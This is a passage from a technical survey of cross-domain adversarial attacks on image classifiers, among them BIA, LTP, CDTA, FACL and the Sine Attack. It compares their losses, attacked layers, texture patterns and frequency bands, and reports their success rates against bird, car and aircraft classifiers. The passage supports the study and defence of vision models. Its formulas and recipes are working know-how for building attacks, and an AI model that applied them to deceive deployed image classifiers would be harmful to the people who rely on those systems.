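Write $f^l(x)$ for the surrogate's activations at layer $l$ and $x'$ for the altered image, which must stay within the budget. Dispersion reduction (DR), from Lu, Jia and colleagues' *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), flattens the activations by minimising their standard deviation:

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{std}\big(f^l(x')\big).$$

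The argument for DR is that a unit responds strongly when it detects a feature in a natural image, and that flattening the layer below always weakens this response, whatever the network's task.

Naseer and colleagues, who had proposed CDA, introduced self-supervised perturbation (SSP) in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), where they also used it to train a network that removes perturbations. SSP compares the altered image with the clean one and maximises a distance $\Delta$ between their features:

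$$\max_{x'}\ \Delta\big(f^l(x'),\ f^l(x)\big).$$

If $x'$ starts equal to $x$, the distance is zero and, for a squared distance, so is its gradient. SSP therefore transforms the image at the first step to create a difference that later steps can enlarge.

LTP, the attack from Nakka and Salzmann's paper, trains a generator, as BIA does. Where BIA lowers the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, LTP maximises their squared distance:

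$$\max_\theta\ \big\|f^l(x') - f^l(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights.

These losses favour different kinds of damage. Suppose a layer has only three units, with activations (3, 4, 0) on the clean image:

| Activations after the attack | Standard deviation (DR lowers it) | Squared distance (LTP raises it) | Cosine (BIA lowers it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0), unchanged | 1.70 | 0 | 1 |
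| (6, 8, 0), doubled | 3.40 | 25 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 2), flat | 0 | 9 | 0.81 |
| (0, 0, 5), moved to the silent unit | 2.36 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling every activation in a layer increases LTP's distance but leaves BIA's cosine similarity unchanged. Making all the activations equal is the best possible outcome for DR, but the layer still resembles the original by LTP's and BIA's measures. Of these three changes, moving all the activity to a previously silent unit is the best for LTP and BIA, but it works against DR because it raises the standard deviation, which DR minimizes.

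Activations can't be negative at the VGG-16 layer that BIA attacks, so the cosine between clean and adversarial features can't fall below 0. It reaches 0 only if every unit that was active on the clean image becomes inactive and others become active instead. In practice, the choice between distance and cosine seems to matter little, since BIA and LTP leave the fine-grained targets with nearly the same average accuracy.

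### BIA's training and its choice of layer

BIA uses only a small part of the surrogate. With VGG-16, the clean and altered photographs pass through the first seven convolutional layers to the third pooling layer, which outputs the 256 maps of 28 by 28 values that the loss compares. These seven layers contain about 1.7 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights. BIA does not use the other nine weight layers, including those that produce the 1,000 class scores.

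No ImageNet label enters the generator's training, although labels did shape those seven layers when VGG-16 itself learned to classify.

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of layer by training generators against shallow, middle and deep layers of all four surrogates. Shallow and middle layers generally worked better across domains, and deep layers worked better on other ImageNet classifiers. They name the best layers for ResNet-152:

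| Layer attacked | Position in ResNet-152 | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2_3 | after 10 of 152 layers | small images with broad labels |
| Conv3_8 | after 34 | birds, cars and aircraft |
| Conv5_3 | after 151 | ImageNet |

Researchers who varied only the attacked layer concluded that low-level features are more similar across domains and high-level features are more specific to one domain. Because nothing else changed, this is the most direct evidence that the choice of layer affects how well an attack transfers between domains.

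The shallowest layer has the most general features, but attacking it doesn't work best on birds and aircraft. Nakka and Salzmann found that attacks on the first layers need a larger perturbation budget. An attacker therefore needs features that the target shares and that a small perturbation can disrupt enough to change the final prediction. Middle layers seem to offer the best compromise for fine-grained targets. Image size may also help explain why shallow layers work better on CIFAR-sized images.

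Other attacks support a similar choice of layer. An earlier version of the DR paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), compared layers on classifiers and object detectors. It recommends the layer just before BIA's pooling layer in VGG-16 and the same block as BIA in ResNet-152. In VGG-16, LTP attacks the convolutional layer just after that pooling layer.

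In ResNet-152, however, LTP's "mid-level" layer is the end of the third of four stages, after 142 of the 152 layers. Nakka and Salzmann chose it by testing about five positions per network. The best position was almost always the same across targets, but these were ImageNet classifiers and detectors of everyday objects. From BIA's test, one would expect a deeper layer to work best for ImageNet targets, so the two results are compatible. However, "middle layer" can refer to very different depths.

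BIA's layer test, like the tuning of random normalisation, measures success on the target datasets, so the choice of Conv3_8 gives BIA a small advantage that a real attacker might not have. This probably has little effect on the VGG-16 results, since LTP chose nearly the same layer using other targets.

The generators that Zhang and colleagues built on a bird classifier also attacked cars and aircraft. The table gives the relative accuracy drop, averaged over targets with SENet154 and SE-ResNet101 backbones:

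| Attack built on the bird classifier | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| BIA | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| BIA with attention | 66% | 41% | 40% |

BIA built on an ImageNet VGG-16 lowers the accuracy of the same car and aircraft classifiers by 25% and 42%. The bird classifier's features therefore carry over to cars and aircraft about as well as VGG-16's, even though the generator trained on fewer than 6,000 pictures of a single subject. However, BIA's effect falls by half between birds and cars, while CDA's falls by only about a fifth, so a feature loss can also lose much of its effect between domains. The bird classifier started from ImageNet weights, so these results don't show what a network learns from birds alone.

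### Averaging over channels

Each layer contains many feature maps, or channels, and not all of them respond to the object. In VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues show one channel that picks out the bird in a photograph and another that responds mostly elsewhere. Their attention variant averages over all $C$ channels, so that the peculiarities of individual ones partly cancel out:

$$A^l = \frac{1}{C}\,\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{C} \big[f^l(x)\big]_i\Big|.$$

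The result is one number per position in the image, which is high where many channels respond to the clean photograph. The loss multiplies both sets of features by these numbers before it takes the cosine:

$$\min_\theta\ \cos\big(A^l \odot f^l(x'),\ A^l \odot f^l(x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Because the weight appears in both vectors, its square determines a position's influence on their dot product. A position with twice the average response counts four times as much, and the background counts for little.

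The method has no parameters to tune, and the attacker doesn't need to compute an attention map for the target image, because the generator has already learned from the weighted loss. For a photograph of a car, an ImageNet VGG-16 and a DCL car classifier produce similar attention maps, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the method domain-agnostic. The generator trained this way responds more to the body of an aircraft and less to the background than the plain BIA generator does.

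On the nine fine-grained targets, attention helps with every surrogate. These are the average accuracies after the attack:

| Surrogate | BIA | BIA with attention | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 51.1% | 40.7% | 10.4 |
| VGG-19 | 58.7% | 42.7% | 16.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.1% | 41.6% | 5.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 29.2% | 20.8% | 8.5 |
| Average | 46.5% | 36.4% | 10.1 |

Averaging over channels helps most when the surrogate is VGG-19, where plain BIA does unexpectedly badly. BIA attacks the same pooling layer in VGG-16 and VGG-19, so the layer's depth can't explain why the plain attack transfers worse from VGG-19. Channels that respond to the wrong things could explain the difference, which is consistent with the gain from averaging over them.

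Attention makes almost no difference on the small-image datasets, where average accuracy after the attack is 62.8% without it and 63.0% with it. The name "domain-agnostic" is therefore too broad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low-resolution pictures have coarser features than ImageNet photographs.

### Why the choice of layer is not enough

DR is the clearest evidence that attacking middle-layer features isn't enough. It barely works even on ImageNet, so the change of domain doesn't explain its weakness. DR probably disrupts features too little, because its loss only measures how flat the activations are and never compares them with those of the clean image.

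Training a generator also makes a large difference. Nakka and Salzmann ran LTP's loss in two ways, once with a generator and once with ten PGD steps on each image. Both versions fooled the surrogate itself at least 94% of the time. Against other ImageNet models, the average fooling rates were:

| Surrogate | Ten steps per image | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 42% | 72% |
| ResNet-152 | 43% | 91% |
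| Inception-v3 | 38% | 94% |
| DenseNet-121 | 56% | 95% |
| SqueezeNet | 31% | 83% |

Both columns use the same loss, so disrupting features alone doesn't guarantee transfer, even between ImageNet models. A generator is trained to produce changes that work across more than a million images, which probably keeps it from exploiting the quirks of a single image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the step-by-step version, which runs for only ten steps and lacks the random transformations that help other step-by-step attacks.

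BIA, which combines a feature loss with a generator, does more damage on the fine-grained targets than SSP or CDA, which each have only one of the two. Both components therefore seem to contribute on these targets too.

Nakka and Salzmann also report two results that fit poorly with a strict division between general middle layers and specific late ones. In the first, generators trained on ImageNet classifiers attacked object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. At a budget of 16, LTP lowered the detectors' mean average precision, the usual score for this task, from 62.7% to 9.3%. CDA, which attacks ImageNet class scores, lowered it to 14.4%, so such an attack can evidently do great damage to a model with a different task.

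The other result comes from ChestXNet, an X-ray classifier also used as a surrogate in the original work on CDA. With this surrogate, LTP fooled ImageNet classifiers 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.0% for CDA. Nakka and Salzmann appear to have attacked the deepest layer they studied in that architecture, where we would expect features to be most specific to X-rays. The success is less surprising if ChestXNet was initialized with ImageNet weights, as X-ray classifiers often are.

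The generator's training images also affected LTP's fooling rate. With the same X-ray surrogate, the rate was 60.4% when the generator trained on X-rays and 70.7% when it trained on a large set of paintings.

### Later attacks on features

The Cross-Domain Transfer-Based Attack (CDTA) changes the surrogate. In 2023, Li, Wu and colleagues, in *CDTA*, argued that a surrogate trained without labels can't overfit to a particular set of classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by showing it two randomly altered copies of each picture and asking for similar outputs. During training they also filtered out fine detail from the pictures and left out alterations that strongly change colour, such as conversion to greyscale. The attack then works on one image at a time and maximises

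$$\sum_{l} \frac{\|h^l(x') - h^l(x)\|_2}{\|h^l(x)\|_2} \;-\; \cos\big(h(x'),\, h(x)\big),$$

where $h$ is the new network and the sum covers three intermediate layers. Dividing by the size of the clean features keeps one layer from dominating the sum. The cosine adds the network's final output, so CDTA attacks shallow, middle and late features together. It also transforms the image at random before each step and smooths the perturbation.

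Li and colleagues tested it on different fine-grained datasets from the usual three, with four target architectures for each. They trained every target from scratch and used a budget of 16. These are average success rates:

| Attack | 400 bird species | 102 flower types | 101 dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 22% | 18% | 51% |
| TI-DIM (DIM with smoothed gradients) | 50% | 16% | 73% |
| DR | 17% | 17% | 47% |
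| SSP | 34% | 18% | 64% |
| BIA with attention | 41% | 19% | 84% |
| CDA | 57% | 21% | 89% |
| CDTA | 82% | 28% | 94% |

CDTA is the strongest on average for all three datasets. More surprisingly, among the older attacks, CDA, which attacks labels, beats BIA with attention on birds, flowers and food. Even TI-DIM, which uses no generator or feature loss, beats BIA with attention on birds. The larger budget may favour some attacks, and the released generators that Li and colleagues used may have had different surrogates. The target models also had no ImageNet pretraining, which could matter more for an attack on features.

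A second comparison tests the argument about labels. Li and colleagues ran their attack on three versions of ResNet-50. These are averages over the four target architectures:

| How the surrogate was trained | Birds | Flowers | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| with ImageNet labels | 65% | 11% | 79% |
| without labels, standard method | 18% | 7% | 41% |
| without labels, CDTA's method | 82% | 28% | 94% |

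Training the surrogate without labels made it much worse until Li and colleagues also changed how they altered the training images, so the absence of labels can't be what makes CDTA strong. They attribute the difference to a better balance between shape and texture in what the network learns. A generator isn't essential either, since CDTA's attack on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 (first row) already did better on birds than CDA or BIA.

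Another approach brings in a second, much more broadly trained model. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, kept BIA's loss on VGG-16 and added guidance from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP represents both kinds of input in the same space, so the attacker can measure how well a picture fits a description. Their PDCL attack adds the loss

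$$\|\phi' - \tau'\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\ \alpha - \|\phi' - \tau\|_2\big)^2,$$

where $\phi'$ represents the altered image, $\tau$ a text with its correct class name and $\tau'$ a text with a wrong one. The wrong name is the one that fits the clean image worst among 16 random classes. The first term pulls the altered image towards the wrong description, and the second pushes it away from the right one until the distance reaches $\alpha = 1$.

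This lowers average accuracy on the nine usual targets to 43.9%, compared with 51.1% for BIA and 48.6% for GAMA, an earlier attack that also uses CLIP. Part of the gain comes from replacing the words "a photo of a" before the class name with 16 vectors learned from ImageNet examples. With those words instead of the vectors, accuracy is 46.7%.

PDCL needs the correct ImageNet label of every training picture, so label information can help an attack cross domains if it is used in a suitable form. But PDCL also uses CLIP, whose training data probably includes many birds, cars and aircraft, and this loosens the rule that the attacker may use only the source domain. Training takes about 33 hours, compared with 12 for BIA. Yang and colleagues compare PDCL only with plain BIA. BIA with attention, published two years earlier, reaches 40.7% with the same surrogate and without CLIP.

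AIM gives the generator a second picture as a guide. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, resize this picture to fit the generator's internal feature maps and compute two quantities from it, a scale $\alpha_i$ and a shift $\beta_i$, which change the features $g^i$ at several points:

$$g^i_{\text{new}} = (1 + \alpha_i)\, g^i + \beta_i .$$

For untargeted attacks, the guide comes from a random wrong class. The loss adds a second cosine term to BIA's. As printed, this term compares the guide with the clean image and leaves out the altered one, so it could not train the generator. Presumably the altered image should replace the clean one. The paper also describes the term inconsistently, in one place as pushing the altered image away from the guide and in another as drawing it closer.

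Whatever its exact form, the term lowers accuracy after the attack from 50.5% to 40.3%. That is below PDCL's 43.9%, but AIM's target models start at 82.8% accuracy and PDCL's at 90.8%. Relative to these starting points, accuracy falls by 51% with AIM and 52% with PDCL. It falls by 55% with both BIA with attention and *NAT*'s attack on single neurons, the latter with one try per image. By this measure, none of the later designs clearly improves on BIA's 2022 attention variant when the surrogate is VGG-16.

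*IDATA* (August 2026), the newest work, describes its diffusion-based attack as unrestricted. Such attacks have no fixed per-pixel limit, so their success rates aren't comparable with results at a budget of 10.

AIM's experiments also provide another test of the older attacks. Li, Ma and Jiang's car and aircraft classifiers differ from the usual ones, judging by their accuracy before the attack. The next table gives relative accuracy drops for ResNet-50 targets with a VGG-16 surrogate, and the share of the ImageNet effect that remains on average:

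| Attack | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54% | 6% | 13% | 28% | 29% |
| CDA | 35% | 22% | 44% | 50% | 110% |
| BIA | 41% | 25% | 41% | 51% | 96% |
| AIM | 65% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 79% |

PGD again loses most of its effect, while BIA loses almost none. CDA keeps only 40% of its effect in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but here it loses none and does as much damage as BIA on the fine-grained targets.

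Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The paper's results table has an aircraft column where the text names a flower dataset, and the classifiers in that column are only 71% to 74% accurate before the attack. Without that column, CDA still keeps 94% and BIA 81%. CDA's ImageNet results also closely match those that Zhang and colleagues report for a smoothed, weaker version of CDA. If Li and colleagues smoothed the images only in the ImageNet test, CDA's share is too high, and would be about 75% when measured against the 51% drop that plain CDA causes in the original ImageNet test.

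Even that is far above 40%. Together with the CDTA results, this suggests that BIA's large lead over CDA depends partly on the particular target models that Zhang and colleagues used and later papers reused. PGD's weakness on fine-grained targets, however, also appears with the new models.

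## Texture patterns that work on many images

An attack on middle-layer features could fool a bird classifier by disrupting the details that identify the bird, such as the edge of a wing bar, or by adding a texture that activates the network's texture detectors so strongly that the bird has little effect on the prediction. Disrupting those details requires a perturbation fitted to the photograph, which should lose its effect on a different one, while a texture should work about equally well on any photograph.

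### Noise made of three sine waves

Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, ran almost exactly this test. Their attacker doesn't know which dataset an image comes from, what classes the target has, or even what image size it expects. Their method, Image Classification Eraser (ICE), trains a network $U$ whose only purpose is to be attacked. The attacker starts with one or more source datasets and a classifier for each, and repeats these steps:

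1. Feed a source image to $U$ and compute the entropy of its output, which is highest when all outputs are equally likely.
2. Change the image by one gradient step that raises this entropy.
3. Show the changed image to the source classifiers and compute their loss on the true label.
4. Adjust the weights of $U$ so that this loss rises.

$U$ has 1,000 outputs, but they don't correspond to classes, and the attack works about equally well with any number above 300. $U$ is trained only so that following its gradient produces perturbations that disrupt all the source classifiers. Because $U$ consists of convolutions and pooling, it accepts images of any size. To attack a new image, the attacker raises the entropy in ten steps, then moves every colour value by the full budget of 15 in the direction it has moved so far.

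The resulting noise looked much the same for every image, so Qin and colleagues tried swapping it. They took 1,000 test images and added the noise made for each one to the other 999. They also added it to images from other datasets, cropped to fit. These are average success rates over four target networks, counting only images that the target first classified correctly:

| Images attacked | Noise made for the same image | For another image in the dataset | For an image from another dataset |
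|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 78.7% | 77.8% and 80.8% |
| 257 ImageNet classes, 56 pixels wide | 85.1% | 90.4% | 88.2% |

Fitting the noise to the image evidently adds almost nothing, and on the second dataset, noise made for a different image worked even better. For ICE, at least, the perturbation carries very little information about the object.

A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed that the noise consists mainly of three sine waves, one for each colour channel. Qin and colleagues then discarded $U$ and optimised the waves directly. Their Sine Attack changes the value of colour channel $j$ at pixel position $(u, v)$ to

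$$x'_j(u,v) = x_j(u,v) + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\sin(a_j u + b_j v + c_j)\big),$$

clipped to the valid range from 0 to 255. The whole attack has nine parameters, three per channel, which set the frequency, direction and starting point of each wave. The sign function turns the waves into stripes of +15 and −15. After optimisation the frequency, $\sqrt{a_j^2 + b_j^2}/2\pi$, is usually around 0.18 cycles per pixel, so the stripes run diagonally and repeat every five or six pixels.

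With CIFAR-10 as the only source, the Sine Attack's stripes fool CIFAR-100 classifiers 80% of the time on average, compared with 69% for ICE. Adding two more source datasets raises ICE to 80.5% but leaves the Sine Attack's rate unchanged, presumably because more data does little to improve a pattern set by only nine numbers.

The stripes also transfer to birds. Qin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to attack three classifiers trained on CUB-200-2011:

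| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 14.4% | 22.7% | 32.6% |
| UAP (one optimised pattern for all images) | 18.2% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| TI-DIM | 40.9% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| CDA | 45.9% | 60.5% | 72.6% |
| ICE | 47.9% | 66.8% | 87.3% |
| Sine Attack | 50.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% |

All of these attacks change every colour value by the full 15, so their results differ because of the pattern, not the amount of noise. FGSM's 14% to 33% roughly shows what a poorly chosen pattern of the same strength can do.

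However, this comparison probably overstates the advantage of ICE and the Sine Attack. The bird images are 112 pixels wide. FGSM, TI-DIM and CDA compute their perturbations at CIFAR-10's 32 pixels and then enlarge them, which stretches a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels into one that repeats every 17 or 18. ICE and the Sine Attack compute theirs at full size. If the scale of the texture matters as much as the sine-wave results suggest, this difference could account for part of their lead.

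The bird classifiers are also weak. At 112 by 112 pixels, they identify only 48% to 55% of the birds before any attack, compared with about 87% for the DCL targets at 448 pixels. Many of their correct answers are probably borderline and easy to overturn. The budget of 15 also matters. On CIFAR-100, with three source datasets, lowering the budget from 15 to 8 cuts the Sine Attack's success from 80% to 48%. The 95% in the table therefore does not indicate how well three sine waves would work against a DCL classifier at the usual budget of 10.

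The stripes are much less effective against other classifiers. Qin and colleagues attacked four public ImageNet classifiers with photographs from 392 classes that none of their source datasets contained. The Sine Attack succeeded on 24% to 43% of the photographs and CDA on 18% to 24%. Against two CIFAR-100 classifiers that had trained on FGSM noise of the same strength, the Sine Attack's success rates were only 16% and 19%. Success varies even among the bird classifiers, from 50% to 95%, so a texture that works on nearly any image against one network may not work against another.

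The same kind of stripes can work on networks trained for a different task, though. They lowered the average precision of RetinaNet, an object detector, from 36.6% to 19.3%.

### One circular texture and the alternatives

The sine waves come from an unusual method, but the stronger attacks on fine-grained classifiers also seem to rely on a few textures. *NAT* observes that LTP and BIA, the two generators trained on middle-layer features, cover every photograph with nearly the same pattern of small circles. To find out why, it compares the surrogate's activations on clean and attacked images at the VGG-16 layer that LTP attacks. Of the layer's 512 channels, LTP changes one a great deal and a handful moderately, and leaves about 424 (83%) largely unaffected.

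They then synthesised one image for each of the eight most disturbed channels, optimised to activate that channel as strongly as possible. All eight images showed similar circular textures, which resemble the pattern in the attacked photographs. The generator had apparently learned to cover photographs with a texture that these channels detect.

LTP's loss covers all 512 channels, but because it uses a squared distance, this concentration can increase it more than small changes spread over many channels. Changing one channel by 10 adds $10^2 = 100$ to the loss, while changing ten channels by 2 each adds only $10 \times 2^2 = 40$. BIA's cosine has a similar weakness, because one very large activation in a channel where activation was previously low is enough to change the direction of the whole feature vector.

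*NAT* trains a separate generator for each channel $j$, using LTP's loss on that channel alone:

$$\max_{\theta_j}\ \big\| f_s^{L,j}(x') - f_s^{L,j}(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Each generator produces its own texture, which again resembles the synthetic image that most strongly activates its channel. The brief first round of training takes 15 minutes per generator, so covering all 512 channels takes about 128 hours of computing before the full training of the best 40 begins.

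One of those 40, the generator for channel 241, produces a pattern that closely resembles those of LTP and BIA. Its average fooling rate over 41 ImageNet models is 43.4%, compared with 44.6% for LTP and 42.0% for BIA. Attacking this one channel is therefore nearly as effective as attacking 512, which shows how much of LTP's strength comes from its circles.

Channel 241 is also one of the weaker choices. The fully trained generators range from 39.6% to 64.4%, and 35 of the 40 beat LTP in *NAT*'s results table (the figure in the text is 37). This fits poorly with the idea that earlier attacks were weak because they disturbed too few channels. Training a generator against a single channel is a narrower objective than LTP's but usually works better, so the choice of texture seems to matter more than the number of channels in the loss. However, the activation counts cover only LTP, and some of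 *NAT*'s generators may well disturb many channels besides their own.

On the fine-grained targets, the top-ranked generator does more damage on average than BIA, LTP or FACL, an attack that separates frequency bands. The averages hide large differences between backbones. Each figure in the next table is the accuracy after the attack, averaged over birds, cars and aircraft:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 | All nine targets |
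|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 33.7% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.9% |
| LTP | 24.1% | 59.9% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| FACL | 23.7% | 53.9% | 54.6% | 44.1% |
| *NAT*, one try | 30.2% | 40.7% | 51.9% | 40.9% |
| *NAT*, ten tries | 6.7% | 14.6% | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| *NAT*, forty tries | 3.1% | 10.3% | 23.7% | 12.4% |

(*NAT*'s own table swaps FACL's results for cars and aircraft, which doesn't affect these averages.)

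With one try, *NAT* is worse than LTP on the ResNet-50 targets. It leaves 36.5% accuracy on birds, compared with 23.6% for LTP, and 30.6% on aircraft, compared with 20.1%. Its overall lead comes from the other two backbones, especially SENet154. LTP's circles work well on ResNet-50, but on SENet154 the top-ranked texture works much better. This fits the explanation in *NAT* that a texture transfers only if the target responds to it. The attack can work without a shared class boundary, but only if the target has similar texture detectors.

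Some of *NAT*'s advantage probably comes from selection. Its top-ranked generator was the best of 512 on another ImageNet classifier, while LTP and BIA chose a layer and then trained one generator per surrogate. *NAT* also attacked only one layer of one surrogate, VGG-16, so it is unknown whether the same channels would stand out in other layers or surrogates.

### Frequency bands

The diagonal stripes and the circles both repeat at a particular scale, which raises the possibility that domains share some scales of detail more than others. FACL-Attack, by Yang and colleagues, builds on this idea. It starts from BIA and uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to divide ImageNet images 224 pixels wide into three frequency bands, with boundaries at 7 and 112. By the usual conversion, the middle band holds waves that repeat every 4 to 64 pixels.

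Yang and colleagues treat the middle frequency band as common to different kinds of image because they associate it with the shape of objects, and they expect low and high frequencies to vary more. They took the band limits from earlier research on making classifiers work on new domains and scaled them to their image size, so the limits were not chosen by comparing ImageNet with images of birds, cars or aircraft.

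FACL changes the generator's training in two ways, one of which is to randomise half of the training images. Yang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 and multiply each low and high frequency by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01, leaving the middle band unscaled. This is meant to keep the generator from depending on frequencies that are likely to differ in another domain.

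The other change adds two terms to BIA's loss. Let $z_m$ be the surrogate's features for a version of the clean image that contains only the middle band, and $z_{lh}$ those for a version with only the low and high bands. A prime marks the same features for the attacked image. Apart from weights, the generator minimises

$$\cos\big(f_s^L(x'), f_s^L(x)\big) + \cos(z_m', z_m) - \cos(z_{lh}', z_{lh}).$$

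The first added term pushes the middle-band features apart. The second keeps the low- and high-band features together, so disturbing them does not help the generator. Neither term adds computation after training.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues trained each version three times. The table gives average accuracy after the attack and the standard deviation over those runs:

| Version | Fine-grained targets | ImageNet targets |
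|---|---|---|
| BIA, retrained | 49.73 ± 1.18 | 24.20 ± 0.71 |
| with randomised images | 46.24 ± 0.21 | 20.28 ± 1.25 |
| with the band loss | 45.36 ± 0.38 | 20.70 ± 0.61 |
| with both | 44.05 ± 1.25 | 19.66 ± 0.67 |

Each change helps by three or four points, more than the variation between runs would explain. Using both gains only 1.3 points over the band loss alone, which could be due to chance.

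It is much less clear whether the gains come from choosing the right frequencies. The random factors change a typical colour value by about 1 at most, far less than the added noise does, and the noise affects all bands equally. When Yang and colleagues randomised the middle band instead, which should have been the wrong choice, accuracy still fell to 48.2%. They suggest the noise may explain this improvement in the attack. Randomising only the high band gave 47.8%. The choice of band therefore changes accuracy by one or two points, about as much as BIA's own runs differ from each other. Moderate changes to the limits between bands also had little effect on the results.

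The terms added by the band loss use the layer just after the one that BIA attacks, so FACL disturbs two layers instead of one. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the second layer from the effect of the bands.

If the middle band were special because domains share it, FACL should improve on BIA more for fine-grained targets than for ImageNet ones. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the gains are nearly equal. FACL lowers accuracy 7.0 points further than BIA's published results on the fine-grained targets and 7.1 points further on the five ImageNet networks outside the VGG family. With VGG-19, the gains are 10.9 and 2.8 points, which fits the theory better. But plain BIA transfers unusually badly from VGG-19, and BIA's attention variant, which uses no frequency bands, improves on it even more than FACL does.

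The attention variant is also stronger with VGG-16, leaving 40.7% accuracy compared with 44.1% for FACL. Combining the two lowers accuracy to 38.5%, so their effects seem to overlap only partly. FACL and BIA's random normalisation each leave about 44% or less on their own, but together they leave 50.1%, hardly better than plain BIA.

The sine waves repeat every five or six pixels, which puts them inside the middle band and gives it some independent support. But the band runs from 4 to 64 pixels, so it would also contain many other patterns. Qin and colleagues link their waves to texture and to research on high frequencies, whereas Yang and colleagues interpret the middle band mainly as shape. The waves appear as stripes with no recognisable shape, but they still fool bird classifiers.

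### Does the perturbation follow the object?

Yang and colleagues also publish images that suggest the opposite. In photographs of an aircraft and a seabird against plain backgrounds, FACL's output concentrates on the object, and maps comparing it with BIA highlight the object's outline. They conclude that the perturbation targets "domain-agnostic semantic" regions. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly for their attention variant, based on its attention maps.

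The pictures show the generator's output before it is clipped to the budget, so the wing can look much more heavily changed than the sky. Clipping removes most of that difference. With a budget of 10, for example, a change of 80 to the wing and a change of 20 to the sky both become 10. The maps mark the positions where the early layers of FACL's generator respond more strongly than those of BIA's generator, so they show what the generator responds to, not where it adds the noise.

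The peak signal-to-noise ratio gives a rough check of how concentrated the perturbation remains after clipping. ImageNet images attacked with FACL have a ratio of 28.61 decibels, which means an average squared change of about 90, where the maximum is 100. Even if every altered value changed by the full 10, only about a tenth of the values could be unaltered on average. The background must therefore receive nearly as much noise as the object in most photographs. BIA's ratio on the same images is 28.71 decibels, so FACL doesn't concentrate its final perturbation more than BIA does.

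The attention variant is harder to dismiss, because giving the object more weight during training makes the attack clearly stronger. But the generator could be learning which texture does the most damage where an object is, and then applying it to the whole picture. Weighting the object would then help because a texture that disturbs the features of a sky or a lawn is of little use if the target model's prediction doesn't depend on the background.

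*NAT*'s repeated tries give better evidence that a texture's success depends partly on the image it covers. Of the fine-grained images on which the top-ranked generator fails, the next nine fool the target on 56%. If the image made no difference, a weaker texture would add nothing to a stronger one. The generator doesn't have to adapt to the object for this to happen, because a fixed pattern can also hide the markings of one bird better than those of another.

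Most of the evidence suggests that these attacks add textures that work on many images, rather than damage tailored to the object. Noise made for one image still works when added to another, the patterns that LTP and BIA produce hardly change between photographs, and a single channel reproduces most of their effect. Swapping noise between images is the most direct test, but Qin and colleagues ran it on small images with their own attack. Adding the noise that BIA makes for a photograph of a warbler to one of a Boeing would show whether the same holds for the attacks that work best on DCL classifiers.

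## Differences between the image collections

ImageNet photographs differ from those in a bird or aircraft dataset in brightness, contrast, size and subject. Any of these differences could weaken an attack, regardless of the labels. But the attacker's choice of training images shouldn't matter much if the attack mostly adds a texture that works on many images.

### Brightness and contrast

A classifier usually normalises an input image by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. For ImageNet models, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the standard deviations are close to 0.226. Zhang and colleagues compared these statistics across their datasets and found large differences. For example, ImageNet's standard deviation is about twice that of SVHN, a set of house-number digits.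 They suspected that a generator trained on one distribution would work less well on others.

Their remedy, random normalisation, changes how the surrogate sees the images while the generator trains. It draws a new mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$ at random and passes both the clean and the altered image through

$$\mathcal{RN}(x) = \sigma \cdot \frac{x - \mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu .$$

If the surrogate then normalises as usual, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cancel out and the network receives $(x-\mu')/\sigma'$. The rest of BIA's training stays the same. Once training ends, the attacker no longer needs the module.

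The published version draws $\mu'$ from a normal distribution around 0.50 and $\sigma'$ from one around 0.75, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. Since 0.75 is more than three times the usual 0.226, the surrogate sees pictures with only about 30% of their normal contrast. The next table gives average accuracy after the attack:

| Surrogate | Fine-grained: BIA | Fine-grained: with random normalisation | Small images: BIA | Small images: with random normalisation |
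|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 51.1% | 43.2% | 59.9% | 57.3% |
| VGG-19 | 58.7% | 47.8% | 59.9% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.1% | 38.7% | 64.6% | 62.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | 29.2% | 27.7% | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| Average | 46.5% | 39.3% | 62.8% | 60.1% |

The module probably does more than prepare the generator for other datasets, because it helps most on ImageNet, where the statistics already match. On the five ImageNet networks outside the surrogate's family, it lowers accuracy by a further 9.6 points with VGG-16 and 5.6 points with DenseNet-169, compared with 7.9 and 1.5 points on the fine-grained targets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the perturbation less specific to one network, as DIM's random resizing does.

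The choice of parameters also suggests this. With $\sigma'$ centred on 0.25, contrast stays near normal on average but varies randomly between draws. Moving the centre to 0.75 accounted for about three of the roughly eight points gained on the fine-grained targets with VGG-16. The random variation in contrast may account for much of the rest.

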